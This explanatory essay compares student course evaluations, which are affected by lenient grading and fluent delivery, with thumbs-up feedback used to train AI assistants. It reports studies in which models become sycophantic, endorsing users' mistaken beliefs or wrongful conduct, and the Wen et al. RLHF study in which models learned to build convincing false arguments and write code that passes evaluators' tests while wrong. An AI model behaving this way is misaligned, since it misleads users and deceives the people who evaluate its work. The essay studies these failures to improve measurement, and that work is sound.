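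Herbert Marsh and Lawrence Roche objected that comparisons within a class are irrelevant to differences in leniency between instructors, and that Greenwald and Gillmore had measured expected grades instead of leniency. Greenwald and Gillmore replied that rating forms probably can't measure leniency directly and that experiments were the best way to study it. The objections have some force. The handwriting result suggests that a student's grade affects all of that student's ratings, but this could happen in every class without lenient instructors getting much higher ratings than strict ones. The workload result mixes subjects, and science courses may combine heavy workloads with low grades regardless of who teaches them.

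The table also tests each explanation as if it had to account for everything. Good teaching could produce part of the 0.45 and leniency the rest, and Greenwald and Gillmore themselves accept that ratings reflect teaching quality to a moderate degree. The Air Force Academy results also point to a mixture. Professors there who raised calculus scores got better ratings, and leniency can't explain this because they had almost no control over the marking. The attribution theory and good teaching can explain it equally well.

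### Changing grades without changing the teaching

An experimenter can separate the effect of lenient grading from that of good teaching by changing the grades but not the teaching. Greenwald and Gillmore cite five such studies in real classrooms, published between 1972 and 1983, in which changing the grades affected ratings. Marsh, Roche and other defenders of ratings considered these studies methodologically flawed. In any such experiment, a student who gets a lower grade than the work deserved has a grievance, so a low rating may be a complaint about unfairness as much as a reaction to the grade.

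Lin, in *A Closer Look at the Relationship between Grades and Teacher Evaluation*, varied what students knew about their grades. One group took midterm exams and saw the results before filling in the evaluation forms, and the other had no midterm. Grades were significantly associated with ratings only in the group with midterms. If good teaching alone explained the association, it should have appeared in both groups, because students learn more from better teachers whether or not they have seen a grade. But a midterm also shows students how much they have learned, so some may have used the results to judge the teaching more accurately.

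Wellesley College, a women's college outside Boston, provided a larger test. In autumn 2004 it capped the average grade at B+, or 3.33 points out of 4, in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students. Most science departments and economics already graded below the cap, so it mainly affected the humanities and the other social sciences. Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2014), in *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College*, compared the two groups of departments before and after the change:

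effect = (after − before, in capped departments) − (after − before, in other departments)

The subtraction removes the effects of anything that influenced the whole college equally. Grades in the capped departments fell by about 0.17 points, a sixth of a letter grade, and the chance of a straight A fell by 14 percentage points. Ratings of professors in those departments fell by 0.11 on a four-point scale, according to the student newspaper The Wellesley News. The share of evaluations in which students did not recommend the professor rose from about 5% to slightly over 7%, as Ju reported in The Key Reporter.

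This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because professors lowered their grades to comply with a rule, not because their teaching had got worse. Students knew about the rule and could have blamed the college rather than their professors. However, fewer students enrolled in the capped departments afterwards, and those who stayed may have rated differently from those who left. Students who had just lost lenient grading may also have minded strict grading more than students elsewhere who have always known it.

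Average marks rose at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea when exams moved online during the pandemic. Researchers there examined more than 125,000 evaluations to see whether students with low grades would stop penalising their lecturers. *Low-scoring students penalise lecturers despite grade inflation* (Times Higher Education, 2022) reports that these students kept doing so. Students were somewhat less likely to retaliate when their own grades improved, but those whose grades rose less than their classmates' still tended to penalise the lecturer. Joonmo Cho, one of the researchers, said the two effects cancelled out. The Washington students had also judged their grades by comparison, but with their own grades in other courses. The pandemic changed the teaching as well as the exams, so the Korean study can't isolate the effect of grades as well as the Wellesley cap can.

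Strict instructors may be able to avoid some of this. In *Fair classroom practices disarm threat of evaluation retaliation against teachers*, McMurray (2018) reports advice from Washington State University researchers that instructors need not worry about revenge in evaluations if students see their classroom practices as fair.

Gilbert and Gilbert (2025), in *Student evaluations of teaching do not reflect student learning*, checked whether higher grades went with more learning at Ross University School of Veterinary Medicine, where students take an external exam in their fifth semester. They matched 160 courses, taken by 12 cohorts, to the relevant sections of that exam. Courses with higher grades got higher ratings. The rank correlation (rho) was 0.35 for median grades and 0.38 for the share of A grades. The correlation between ratings and external exam scores was −0.18. If good teaching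 were the main reason grades and ratings rose together, ratings should have risen with exam scores too.

The negative correlation is weak. Its square is about 0.03, and if the 160 courses are independent, the 95% interval runs from about −0.33 to −0.03. But the courses span 12 cohorts, with about 13 per cohort, so many are presumably the same course taught again. If repetition cut the effective sample size to 100, the interval would include zero. Students may also prefer some subjects for reasons unrelated to their exam performance. The data give no sign that courses with higher grades and ratings taught more, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that popular courses teach less.

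### Agreement as a generous grade

When an assistant tells users they are right, the effect may be much like that of a good grade. It is pleasant to hear, and it may or may not be deserved. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its influence in a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two replies. They had a language model, GPT-4, compare 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as how truthful each reply was and whether it matched the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature mattered:

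P(A preferred to B) = σ( α1 φ1 + α2 φ2 + ... )

Here φ is 1 if reply A has more of a feature than reply B, −1 if less, and 0 if equal. Each α is a feature's weight, and σ is the same logistic function that turns a reward model's score into a probability. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it had not been fitted to, about the same percentage as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

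No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but crowdworkers also preferred truthful replies. If both features had a weight of 0.24, which raises that chance from 50% to 56%, a reply that echoed a false belief would do as well as an otherwise similar reply that corrected it.

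Sharma and colleagues tested such conflicts with 266 misconceptions. For each, they compared a persuasive reply that agreed with the user's mistake, a brief correction, and a correction that explained why the user was wrong. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply higher than the brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained correction, but less often for harder misconceptions.

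People may accept an unwelcome verdict more readily if they can see the reasons for it, which fits both the difference an explanation made here and the advice about fairness in the classroom. However, the crowdworkers were judging someone else's mistake, and a user who holds the mistaken belief has more reason to resist correction. On the other hand, the agreeing replies were unusually persuasive, because Sharma and colleagues had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

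Optimising for the Claude 2 reward model's scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 replies to a prompt and kept the one with the highest score, the chosen replies were less likely to repeat users' mistakes or adopt their wrong answers. They were still more sycophantic than replies chosen by the same reward model when it was prompted to favour the truth. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the assistant became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to adjust its feedback on a text to match the user's opinion of it. Some sycophancy existed before this stage, so human ratings can't have been its only source.

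### When the user's own conduct is in question

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied personal advice, where users have more at stake than crowdworkers do. They first used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other members vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The members had blamed the poster in all 2,000 cases, but 11 AI models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of them on average.

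They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four dilemmas from the forum, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. One of these also varied whether the reply's tone was warm or neutral, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a model that was either sycophantic or not. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy on seven-point scales.

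| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the sycophantic replies roughly 9% to 15% higher in quality. After discussing a real conflict with a sycophantic model, they felt about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 50% of participants who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Participants trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

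As at the veterinary school, ratings and the outcome moved in opposite directions, but random assignment makes the cause much clearer here. It is less certain that the outcome was worse for the real conflicts, because some participants may have been in the right and had nothing to apologise for. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions straight after one conversation, not what people later did.

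Their experiments had no neutral reply, because participants often read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't show whether people rewarded flattery or punished criticism, just as a low rating from a disappointed student could be either a missing reward or a penalty. This hardly matters for training, because a reward model learns from the difference between the two kinds of reply, and that difference favoured sycophancy.

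### Deserved and undeserved agreement

Many high grades are earned, and users are often right, so a preference for agreement is only a problem if it extends to cases where the user is wrong. To distinguish these cases, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), used a language model to judge whether the claims in users' messages were valid and how far each reply agreed with them. The model's judgement of whether a reply agreed inappropriately matched that of most human reviewers in 92% of 299 test cases.

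They applied this to three datasets of human choices between replies. Their main measure was the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. In the table, "wrong moral claims" are invalid claims about morality or relationships.

| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Wrong moral claims |
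|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as the user | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often concentrated where agreement is appropriate. This fits HH-RLHF, the collection that Sharma and colleagues had analysed, and Community Alignment well. It fits Chatbot Arena less well, and Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to thumbs-up feedback because real users vote on replies to their own questions. There, the preference for agreement was much stronger for wrong moral claims than for valid factual ones, and it rose from 7.8% when little was at stake to 16.3% when a lot was. However, replies in Chatbot Arena usually come from two different models, so the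 more agreeable reply may sometimes have won because its model was better in other ways.

A developer can separate deserved from undeserved agreement with an experiment on questions that have a known answer. Suppose that agreeing with the user adds a percentage points to a reply's thumbs-up rate, and that being correct adds c. A reply that agrees with a user who is right gets both. If the user is wrong, the agreeing reply gets a and the correction gets c. The advantage of agreeing is then

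user right: D_right = a + c

user wrong: D_wrong = a − c

so a = (D_right + D_wrong) / 2. If agreement gained 14 points when users were right and 4 when they were wrong, it would be worth 9 points in itself and correctness 5. The figures for valid factual claims and wrong moral claims can't go into this formula, because they concern different kinds of question. It would be safer to run the experiment with volunteers who know that some replies may be false.

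Even if users reward only correctness, training can still produce sycophancy. Suppose a is zero and users are right 90% of the time. Agreeing replies still have an average advantage of 0.9c − 0.1c, or 0.8c. Agreement is easier to recognise than correctness, so a reward model may learn to score agreement highly, even in the 10% of conversations where the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the same possibility.

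Replacing users with an AI judge doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a model write a scoring guide for each. They trained one small model on each guide and another on its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the guides agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. When they chose values at random, the effects went in both directions.

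Sycophancy can also increase after training. Across 14 models, placing a short profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The profiles and questions were synthetic, so these figures don't show how often user profiles increase sycophancy in ordinary use. Still, a developer who finds sycophancy in a deployed assistant can't assume that thumbs-up feedback caused it.

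### Flattery that users notice

Some users dislike being flattered. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, all from the second half of 2025. Many users were irritated when replies opened by praising their question. Others tested the assistant for flattery, for instance by proposing a business idea they knew was bad, pretending to be someone else or putting the same question to a rival product. But some people coping with trauma or isolation wanted the affirmation and found it helpful.

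Noshin and colleagues searched for words associated with sycophancy, so their sample over-represents people who had noticed it. How those people noticed it is more informative. Anyone can spot a gushing compliment, but users have to know the right answer already to recognise undeserved agreement, and most people ask because they don't. Students can recognise lenient grading more easily because they can compare their grades with their classmates' and with their own in other courses, while users seldom see what the assistant told anyone else.

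Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". A warm, human-like tone reduced the extra trust people placed in a sycophantic model's integrity, which suggests that some became suspicious when a model was both friendly and agreeable. The tone had no significant effect on how they rated the reply's quality. If thumbs-up feedback follows the same pattern, users will at most penalise obvious compliments, and training on their ratings could remove the praise but leave the undeserved agreement. A developer could test this by randomly adding only an opening compliment to some replies, and separately varying whether the reply agrees with a user who is wrong.

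## Entertaining lectures and well-presented answers

Good grades and agreeable answers please people by reflecting well on them. People can also like a lecture because the lecturer is funny or speaks well, or an AI reply because it sounds confident and looks tidy. Good delivery is less clearly a source of bias in ratings than lenient grading, because it may hold students' attention and help them learn. Researchers have therefore had to find out whether it raises ratings more than it raises learning.

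### The actor who knew nothing

The best-known experiment on delivery is a hoax from 1973. Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired a Hollywood actor and introduced him as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an expert on mathematics and human behaviour. According to *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students’ Perceptions of Instructors*, by Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues, he based a lecture on game theory and medical education on a five-page magazine article for general readers. He followed instructions to make it meaningless, with contradictions, repetition, irrelevant stories and vague, unexplained references. Over 90% of the audience found it interesting and well organised. According to Armstrong (1980), 55 social workers, psychologists, psychiatrists, educators and administrators heard the talk over three sessions, and none of them realised it was nonsense.

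Critics of course evaluations have cited Dr. Fox ever since, but the experiment had serious flaws. It had no comparison group, and the listeners were professionals, not students. They answered yes-or-no questions, and people tend to agree with statements regardless of content. A bigger problem is that nobody tested the listeners or asked them whether they had learned anything, as Ware himself acknowledged a year later in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* (Ware and Williams, 1974). The original article suggested that satisfied students might only have an illusion of learning, but it had no evidence that these listeners had that illusion.

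Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad later asked students whether they had learned anything from the Dr. Fox lecture, a question missing from the original study. They showed the original film to university students, according to Kurtz's *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson* (2014). In different versions, they dropped the flattering introduction, replaced the yes-or-no answers with six-point scales, reversed the wording of the statements and warned students about the tendency to agree. They also showed the film to graduate students who had studied game theory. The students still rated Dr. Fox favourably, but almost all of them said they had learned nothing. Peer and Babad conclude in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014) that students enjoyed the lecture without believing they had learned from it.

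Some of the hoax's reputation may come from people who never saw it. Another researcher wrote to 70 authors who had cited the 1973 article, and only five of the 48 who replied had watched the film. Babad admitted that he too had once cited it without watching it.

### Varying delivery and content separately

A lecture with no content is a poor guide to ordinary teaching, so Ware and Williams brought the actor back to record three versions of a lecture on the biochemistry of memory, with 26, 14 or 4 substantive points. The versions with fewer points had more unrelated examples and circular discussion. The actor recorded each version twice, once with enthusiasm, humour and warmth and once without. The researchers used random numbers to divide 207 students at Southern Illinois University into groups. Each student watched one recording, filled in an 18-item rating form and took a 26-question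 test.

| | 26 points | 14 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score, expressive delivery | 12.5 | 10.9 | 9.5 |
| Test score, flat delivery | 9.5 | 7.7 | 8.4 |
| Rating, expressive delivery | 58.0 | 59.1 | 53.9 |
| Rating, flat delivery | 48.7 | 35.5 | 34.4 |

Expressive delivery raised test scores as well as ratings. Students who heard only four points from a lively lecturer did as well on the test as those who heard all 26 from a dull one. Ware and Williams couldn't tell whether the lively lectures taught more or just motivated students to try harder on the test. Either way, the ratings exaggerated the benefit, since expressive delivery raised them by about 1.3 standard deviations and test scores by about 0.7, averaged over the three levels of content.

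Delivery also changed how much content affected ratings. With flat delivery, cutting the lecture from 26 points to 4 lowered its rating by 14.3. With expressive delivery, the same cut lowered it by only 4.1, which was not statistically significant. Ware and Williams concluded that students don't register differences in content when the lecturer is expressive. That is a little too strong, because with only about 35 students per group, the 95% interval for the 4.1 drop runs from roughly −2 to 11. Students may have noticed the missing content and marked the lecture down slightly. Still, expressive delivery seems to have hidden much of the rating difference needed to rank equally expressive lecturers by content, which a fixed bonus for delivery would have left intact.

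### Smooth and halting lecturers

The expressive lectures contained jokes and stories that the flat ones lacked. In 2013, Shana Carpenter and other psychologists kept every word the same and filmed an instructor giving a one-minute explanation in two ways. In one video she stood facing the camera and spoke fluently without notes. In the other she hunched over a desk, read from notes and stumbled over her words. Students rated the instructor's effectiveness and related qualities at 4.2 out of 5 on average in the fluent video and 1.5 in the halting one, but remembered about the same amount from each. Those who saw the fluent video expected to remember about twice as much as they did.

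Few people lose interest in one minute, so Carpenter and colleagues repeated the comparison with a 22-minute lecture on signal detection theory, the study of how observers distinguish a signal from noise. Students saw identical slides and heard the same instructor speak either smoothly or with pauses, "ums" and sentences that trailed off. Witherby and Carpenter later showed the same recordings to students on their own computers (*The Impact of Lecture Fluency and Technology Fluency on Students’ Online Learning*). The table gives the smooth version's advantage in each of the five experiments, with ratings in standard deviations and test scores in percentage points.

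| Setting and time of test | Students | Rated effectiveness | Score students predicted | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, immediately | 70 | +1.26 | 0 | +1 |
| Laboratory, after 10 minutes | 102 | +0.53 | −4 | −6 |
| Laboratory, next day | 91 | +1.14 | +6 | +8 |
| Online, immediately | 112 | +0.59 | +5 | +6 |
| Online, immediately | 214 | +0.62 | +2 | +1 |

In an average of the experiments weighted by number of students, smooth delivery raised rated effectiveness by about 0.75 standard deviations. It raised test scores by about 2 percentage points (interval about −2 to 5), or less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The only significant gain in learning was on the next-day test. If students forget a halting lecture faster than a smooth one, immediate tests would understate the benefit of smooth delivery.

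Other experiments also disagree about learning. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues state their result in their title, *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*. But in *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*, Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020) ran three experiments in which students recalled the material freely instead of choosing from a list of answers, and the fluent lecturer did improve learning. Smooth delivery probably helps students learn a little under some conditions, but it raises ratings far more than the test scores justify.

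Smooth delivery affected students' beliefs about their own learning less consistently than it affected their ratings. It did not significantly change the scores students predicted in any of the five experiments with the longer lecture. But in three of them, students who heard the smooth version gave higher answers when asked more generally how well they had learned the material. Predicting a test score may direct students' attention to the difficulty of the material, while the general question may let their impression of the lecturer influence them more. In the next-day experiment, most students said they had based their predictions on the material or on their own ability. The 12 students in the smooth group who had relied heavily on the instructor were overconfident, but they are too few to support a firm conclusion.

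A good impression can also raise ratings of things that have not changed. In the larger online experiment, students rated the audio quality at 82 out of 100 with the smooth speaker and 71 with the halting one, although Witherby and Carpenter had not deliberately altered it. Students at the University of Washington who expected better grades also rated their classrooms higher, although other students used the same rooms.

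Snacks can raise ratings. Youmans and Jee (2007) had an experimenter offer chocolate to three of six discussion sections before the students filled in their evaluations, and those sections gave higher ratings. Hessler and colleagues (2018) divided 118 medical students into 20 groups and gave half the groups cookies during a session on emergency medicine. Students with cookies gave better ratings to the teachers and even to the course material. Six sections is a very small sample, and the cookies may have made the session itself more pleasant or helped hungry students concentrate. The studies show that small treats can influence ratings on the day, but they don't show that treats could make up for a bad term.

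### Why useful effort can feel like failure

Students can't observe their own learning directly, so they infer it, partly from how easily they followed the lesson. Ease is often a sensible clue, since people find familiar material easier to follow. But a lecturer can make an explanation easier to follow without making it easier to remember or use. Carpenter and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which people expected to remember information better when it appeared in larger type, but didn't. Material repeated immediately also seems well learned, because it is still in short-term memory and comes to mind easily, even though spacing out practice produces more durable learning. In one experiment, students still believed that immediate repetition had worked better after they had learned more from spaced practice.

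Effort, by contrast, can lead students to underrate a lesson. Students who try to solve a problem before seeing the solution discover what they don't understand and have to think harder about it. This can improve learning, but they also get confused and make mistakes. If they take those as signs that the lesson is failing, they will rate it below a lecture that taught them less.

In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues tested this with 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard. In the twelfth week of term, they randomly split each course between two rooms for two classes. For the class on static equilibrium, one instructor gave a polished lecture while the other had students work through the problems in small groups before explaining the solutions. For the class on fluids, the instructors swapped methods, so every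 student experienced both. Both rooms used the same handouts, slides and solutions, and someone who had not seen the teaching materials wrote the tests.

After each class, students filled in a short survey and answered 12 multiple-choice questions. The survey asked how much they felt they had learned, how much they enjoyed the class, what they thought of the instructor, and whether they wanted all their physics courses taught that way. Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the questions after the active class, but their combined survey ratings were 0.56 standard deviations lower.

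In interviews with 17 of the students, 15 described the active class as disjointed compared with the lecture, and 14 mentioned frustration or confusion. None complained about group work. Students who knew more physics beforehand judged their learning somewhat more accurately, which fits the idea that beginners rely more on how easy a lesson feels because they have less knowledge to judge by. Deslauriers and colleagues also found that students felt they had learned more when they thought the instructor was fluent. This evidence is weaker because the study measured fluency by whether students agreed that the instructor "was effective at teaching". The result may only show that students who give one good rating tend to give another.

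The students in the Bocconi model gave demanding teachers low ratings because they disliked effort, not because they misjudged its results. At Harvard, even students who cared only about learning could have preferred the method that taught them less. An evaluation form could separate enjoyment from learning only if students noticed the difference, as they did with Dr. Fox.

Active teaching doesn't always feel worse. Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, used nearly the same design and survey as the Harvard study with 146 second-year medical students. The active sessions raised test scores by 0.27 standard deviations and the feeling of learning by 0.56, the same amount by which it fell at Harvard. One possible reason is that these students had worked in teams the year before. Another is that they discussed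 each question for only a minute or two before the instructor explained the answer, so they may have had less time to get stuck. The trial did not vary either factor, so neither explanation is certain.

Learning and the feeling of learning rose together on average, but they matched less well among the stronger students. Students in the top half of the previous year's grades felt they had learned more from the active sessions, by 0.48 standard deviations, but their scores rose by only 0.05, which was not significant. Using the survey, the medical school would have chosen the better method but had a poor idea of who benefited.

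Reactions to a single class may also change over a term. In the Harvard Gazette's *Lessons in learning*, Deslauriers said that overall course evaluations had gone up in every Harvard course he and his colleagues had converted to active learning. In one such course, the instructor spent 20 minutes near the start explaining why useful effort can feel unproductive. By the end, over 65% of students reported feeling significantly better about the effectiveness of active learning, though there was no comparison group without the talk. But the gap in perceived learning persisted through the course in *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, where 67.5% of students in classrooms with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in lecture-based ones. Students were not randomly assigned, so the courses may have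 differed in other ways.

### Polished replies and hidden mistakes

Users who don't know the answer to their own question have to judge an AI reply partly by how it reads. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites earlier research in which people approved flawed replies because they were assertive or long. It also cites a model that learned from upvotes on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange to write longer replies of lower quality. Length and formatting affect votes on Chatbot Arena too, and its operators now adjust the rankings for them. The evidence that warmth has a similar effect is weaker, since a warm tone made no significant difference to quality ratings in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

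Wen and colleagues tested what happens when training rewards replies for looking right. They applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to a small model that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. They trained one version with a reward model built on judgements of similar arguments, and another with one built on Chatbot Arena votes. They also trained a second small model to write programs, but had too few human judgements to build a reward model for it. They rewarded it for passing two simple tests, because people checking programs in a pilot study had relied on about two simple tests each.

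The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge replies from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per question and the students had ten, and both groups earned more for correct judgements. The last row of the table covers only questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, so a shift to easier or harder questions can't explain the change.

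| | Reading, judgements of arguments | Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more replies after training, but the models hardly became more accurate. With the Chatbot Arena reward, accuracy fell by 1.8 points. Evaluators chose between two possible answers, and their error rate of 58.5% was worse than random guessing.

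The trained models selected or invented supporting evidence and built consistent arguments around false claims. The programs they wrote were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for, and some passed the evaluators' tests despite being wrong. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, since the same training method worked with a better reward.

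The actor playing Dr. Fox was told to hide the lack of content. Nobody told these models to hide their mistakes, but training favoured whatever won approval, and persuasive errors did. The models had 7 billion parameters and were weak even for 2024, and current assistants make far fewer mistakes on such tasks, so the percentages can't show how often today's users accept wrong answers. Greater accuracy doesn't remove the incentive, though, because a reward for looking right still favours a convincing mistake wherever the assistant can't find the right answer.

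A developer can measure the problem in a current assistant by adapting Ware and Williams's design. It would prepare correct and incorrect replies to the same questions, write each in a plain and a polished style, and show volunteers one at random. It should compare how much more often people like correct replies than incorrect ones in each style, as in this invented example:

| | Plain | Polished |
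|---|---|---|
| Correct replies that people like | 50% | 70% |
| Incorrect replies that people like | 20% | 60% |
| Difference | 30 points | 10 points |

Polish raises approval by 30 points on average here. Subtracting 30 points from every polished reply would leave 40% for correct ones and 30% for incorrect ones, still a difference of only 10 points. This would remove the average advantage of polished replies but couldn't recover the information about correctness that polish has hidden.

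The developer would have to decide what counts as style. They can change headings without changing what a reply claims, but replacing "probably" with "certainly" changes the claim. A longer reply may be padded, or it may include the working that lets a user catch an error. Testing length, formatting and confidence separately would show which of them makes mistakes harder to spot.

### Students who learn with an AI tutor

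When an AI assistant teaches, researchers can compare users' impressions with a test of what they learned, just as in a classroom. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) did this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. After a teacher reviewed a math topic, students practised with their usual materials, with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, or with a version designed to give hints without revealing the answer. They then took an exam without AI.

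Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI but 17% lower in the exam. Students with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher in practice and about the same as the group without AI in the exam. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who had received hints overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

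This looks like the reverse of the Harvard result. The chatbot removed the effort of solving problems, and students did not notice what they had lost. But they were judging their own learning and performance, not rating individual replies, so the trial doesn't directly test thumbs-up feedback. Their impressions may have correctly favoured the hint-giving version over the ordinary one, but they would have been a much worse guide to whether either version was better than practising without AI.

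GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models make fewer mistakes in school mathematics. That could help students who study the explanations, but it could also make copying more rewarding because the copied answer is more likely to be right. A developer would need to repeat the exam with its own assistant to find out which effect is larger.

### The value of enjoyment

A defender of ratings could reply that enjoyment has value even when students learn nothing from it that day. Students who enjoy a subject may attend more classes and take further courses in it, and an exam at the end of one lecture would not measure these effects. *Practice with feedback versus lecture* (2025) provides some evidence for the concern behind this argument. It reports that participants learned at least 15% faster when practice and feedback replaced lectures entirely, but that the method could undermine interest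 among less confident students. A student who loses interest and drops the subject may end up knowing less, despite learning faster at first.

The fluency experiments only partly support the argument. In the larger online study, students who heard the smooth lecturer said they would be more likely to watch the lectures if they took the course (3.25 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.59 for the other students). They were also more willing to recommend the course, but their interest in the material and motivation to learn it were not significantly higher. In the smaller online study, students' willingness to watch the lectures or recommend the course was not significantly higher either. All these answers concerned an imaginary course. A university could study real courses by recording whether students of highly rated instructors go on to take more courses in the subject, and how they do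 in them.

Continued use of an AI assistant is a less reliable sign of benefit than continued study of a subject. Students who stay in a subject will face more exams, so their university can eventually see whether they learned. Users can return to an assistant indefinitely without anyone checking whether it helps them, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to the models that flattered them. Enjoyment may be most of what a user wants from a bedtime story or a joke, so a thumbs-up measures the target outcome fairly directly in those cases. When a user is studying for an exam, a developer should record enjoyment and learning separately to see when the assistant is increasing one while reducing the other.

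## Changing what is asked, when, and of whom

Universities that distrust their course evaluations but want to keep them can change the questions, the date or the people who answer. How much a change helps depends on the kind of error it removes. Write a single rating as

rating = q + b + e

where q is the target outcome, b is what contaminants such as a generous grade or a fluent delivery add, and e is noise, such as one student's bad morning. Averaging n independent ratings shrinks the noise in proportion to 1/√n but leaves b as large as before. A department with 15 forms per class can gain a lot from a less noisy form. A developer with millions of thumbs already has precise averages, so it should mainly look for changes that reduce b.

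### Specific questions and shorter scales

One common proposal is to replace the overall score with questions about things students have observed. Advice on St. Olaf College's website, for example, is to ask about learning and specific instructional practices instead of about instructors in general. A student asked whether the instructor returned work within two weeks has less room to express general liking than one asked to rate the instructor's "effectiveness".

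Students don't always keep the two apart, though. Peterson, Biederman and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating gender bias in student evaluations of teaching*, cite an experiment in which an instructor's apparent gender affected even ratings of how quickly grades came back. The Washington students who expected better grades rated their instructors' handwriting more highly. In Uttl's reanalysis, ratings of preparation and organisation tracked learning no better than overall ratings did. Specific questions give instructors something to act on, and they may reduce noise because students interpret them more uniformly, but these results give little reason to expect them to remove much of b.

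The nearest AI equivalent is the list of reasons that some assistants show after a thumbs-down. It lets a developer separate "wrong" from "too long" or "refused to help" and treat each complaint differently. But users can only give reasons for faults they notice, so the list never appears when a user gives a thumbs-up to a flattering reply that misled them.

Developers also have less need than universities to ask raters what happened. Only the students sat through the course, but developers may have the full text of a conversation and can check whether a reply mentioned any risks. Developers would learn more by asking users about things the text doesn't contain, such as what they already knew and what they did next.

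Another option is to read what users write in reply. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a language model decides whether a user's reaction is a clear verdict on the assistant's result. Sarcasm, hedging, silence and thanks for the effort don't count. If the verdict is clear, the model scores it from 0 for "wrong" to 100 for "exactly right". This should remove some politeness from the signal, but a user the assistant has fooled can still give a clear verdict.

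The number of points on the scale can matter too. Lauren Rivera and András Tilcsik (2019) studied a North American university that switched from a ten-point to a six-point scale. Women in the most male-dominated fields got lower ratings than men on the ten-point scale, but the gap disappeared on the six-point scale. The researchers then showed people an identical lecture transcript, varying the instructor's gender and the scale, and found the same pattern. They argue that people associate a ten with brilliance, which they more readily attribute to men, but don't associate a six out of six with it.

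This change reduces a contaminant, but only in the scores. Students may think what they thought before and have fewer ways to express it. The finding can't improve thumbs-up feedback much, because that scale already has only two values. It is more relevant to paid raters, who often score replies on longer scales and might reserve the top mark for a style they associate with intelligence.

### Warning raters about bias

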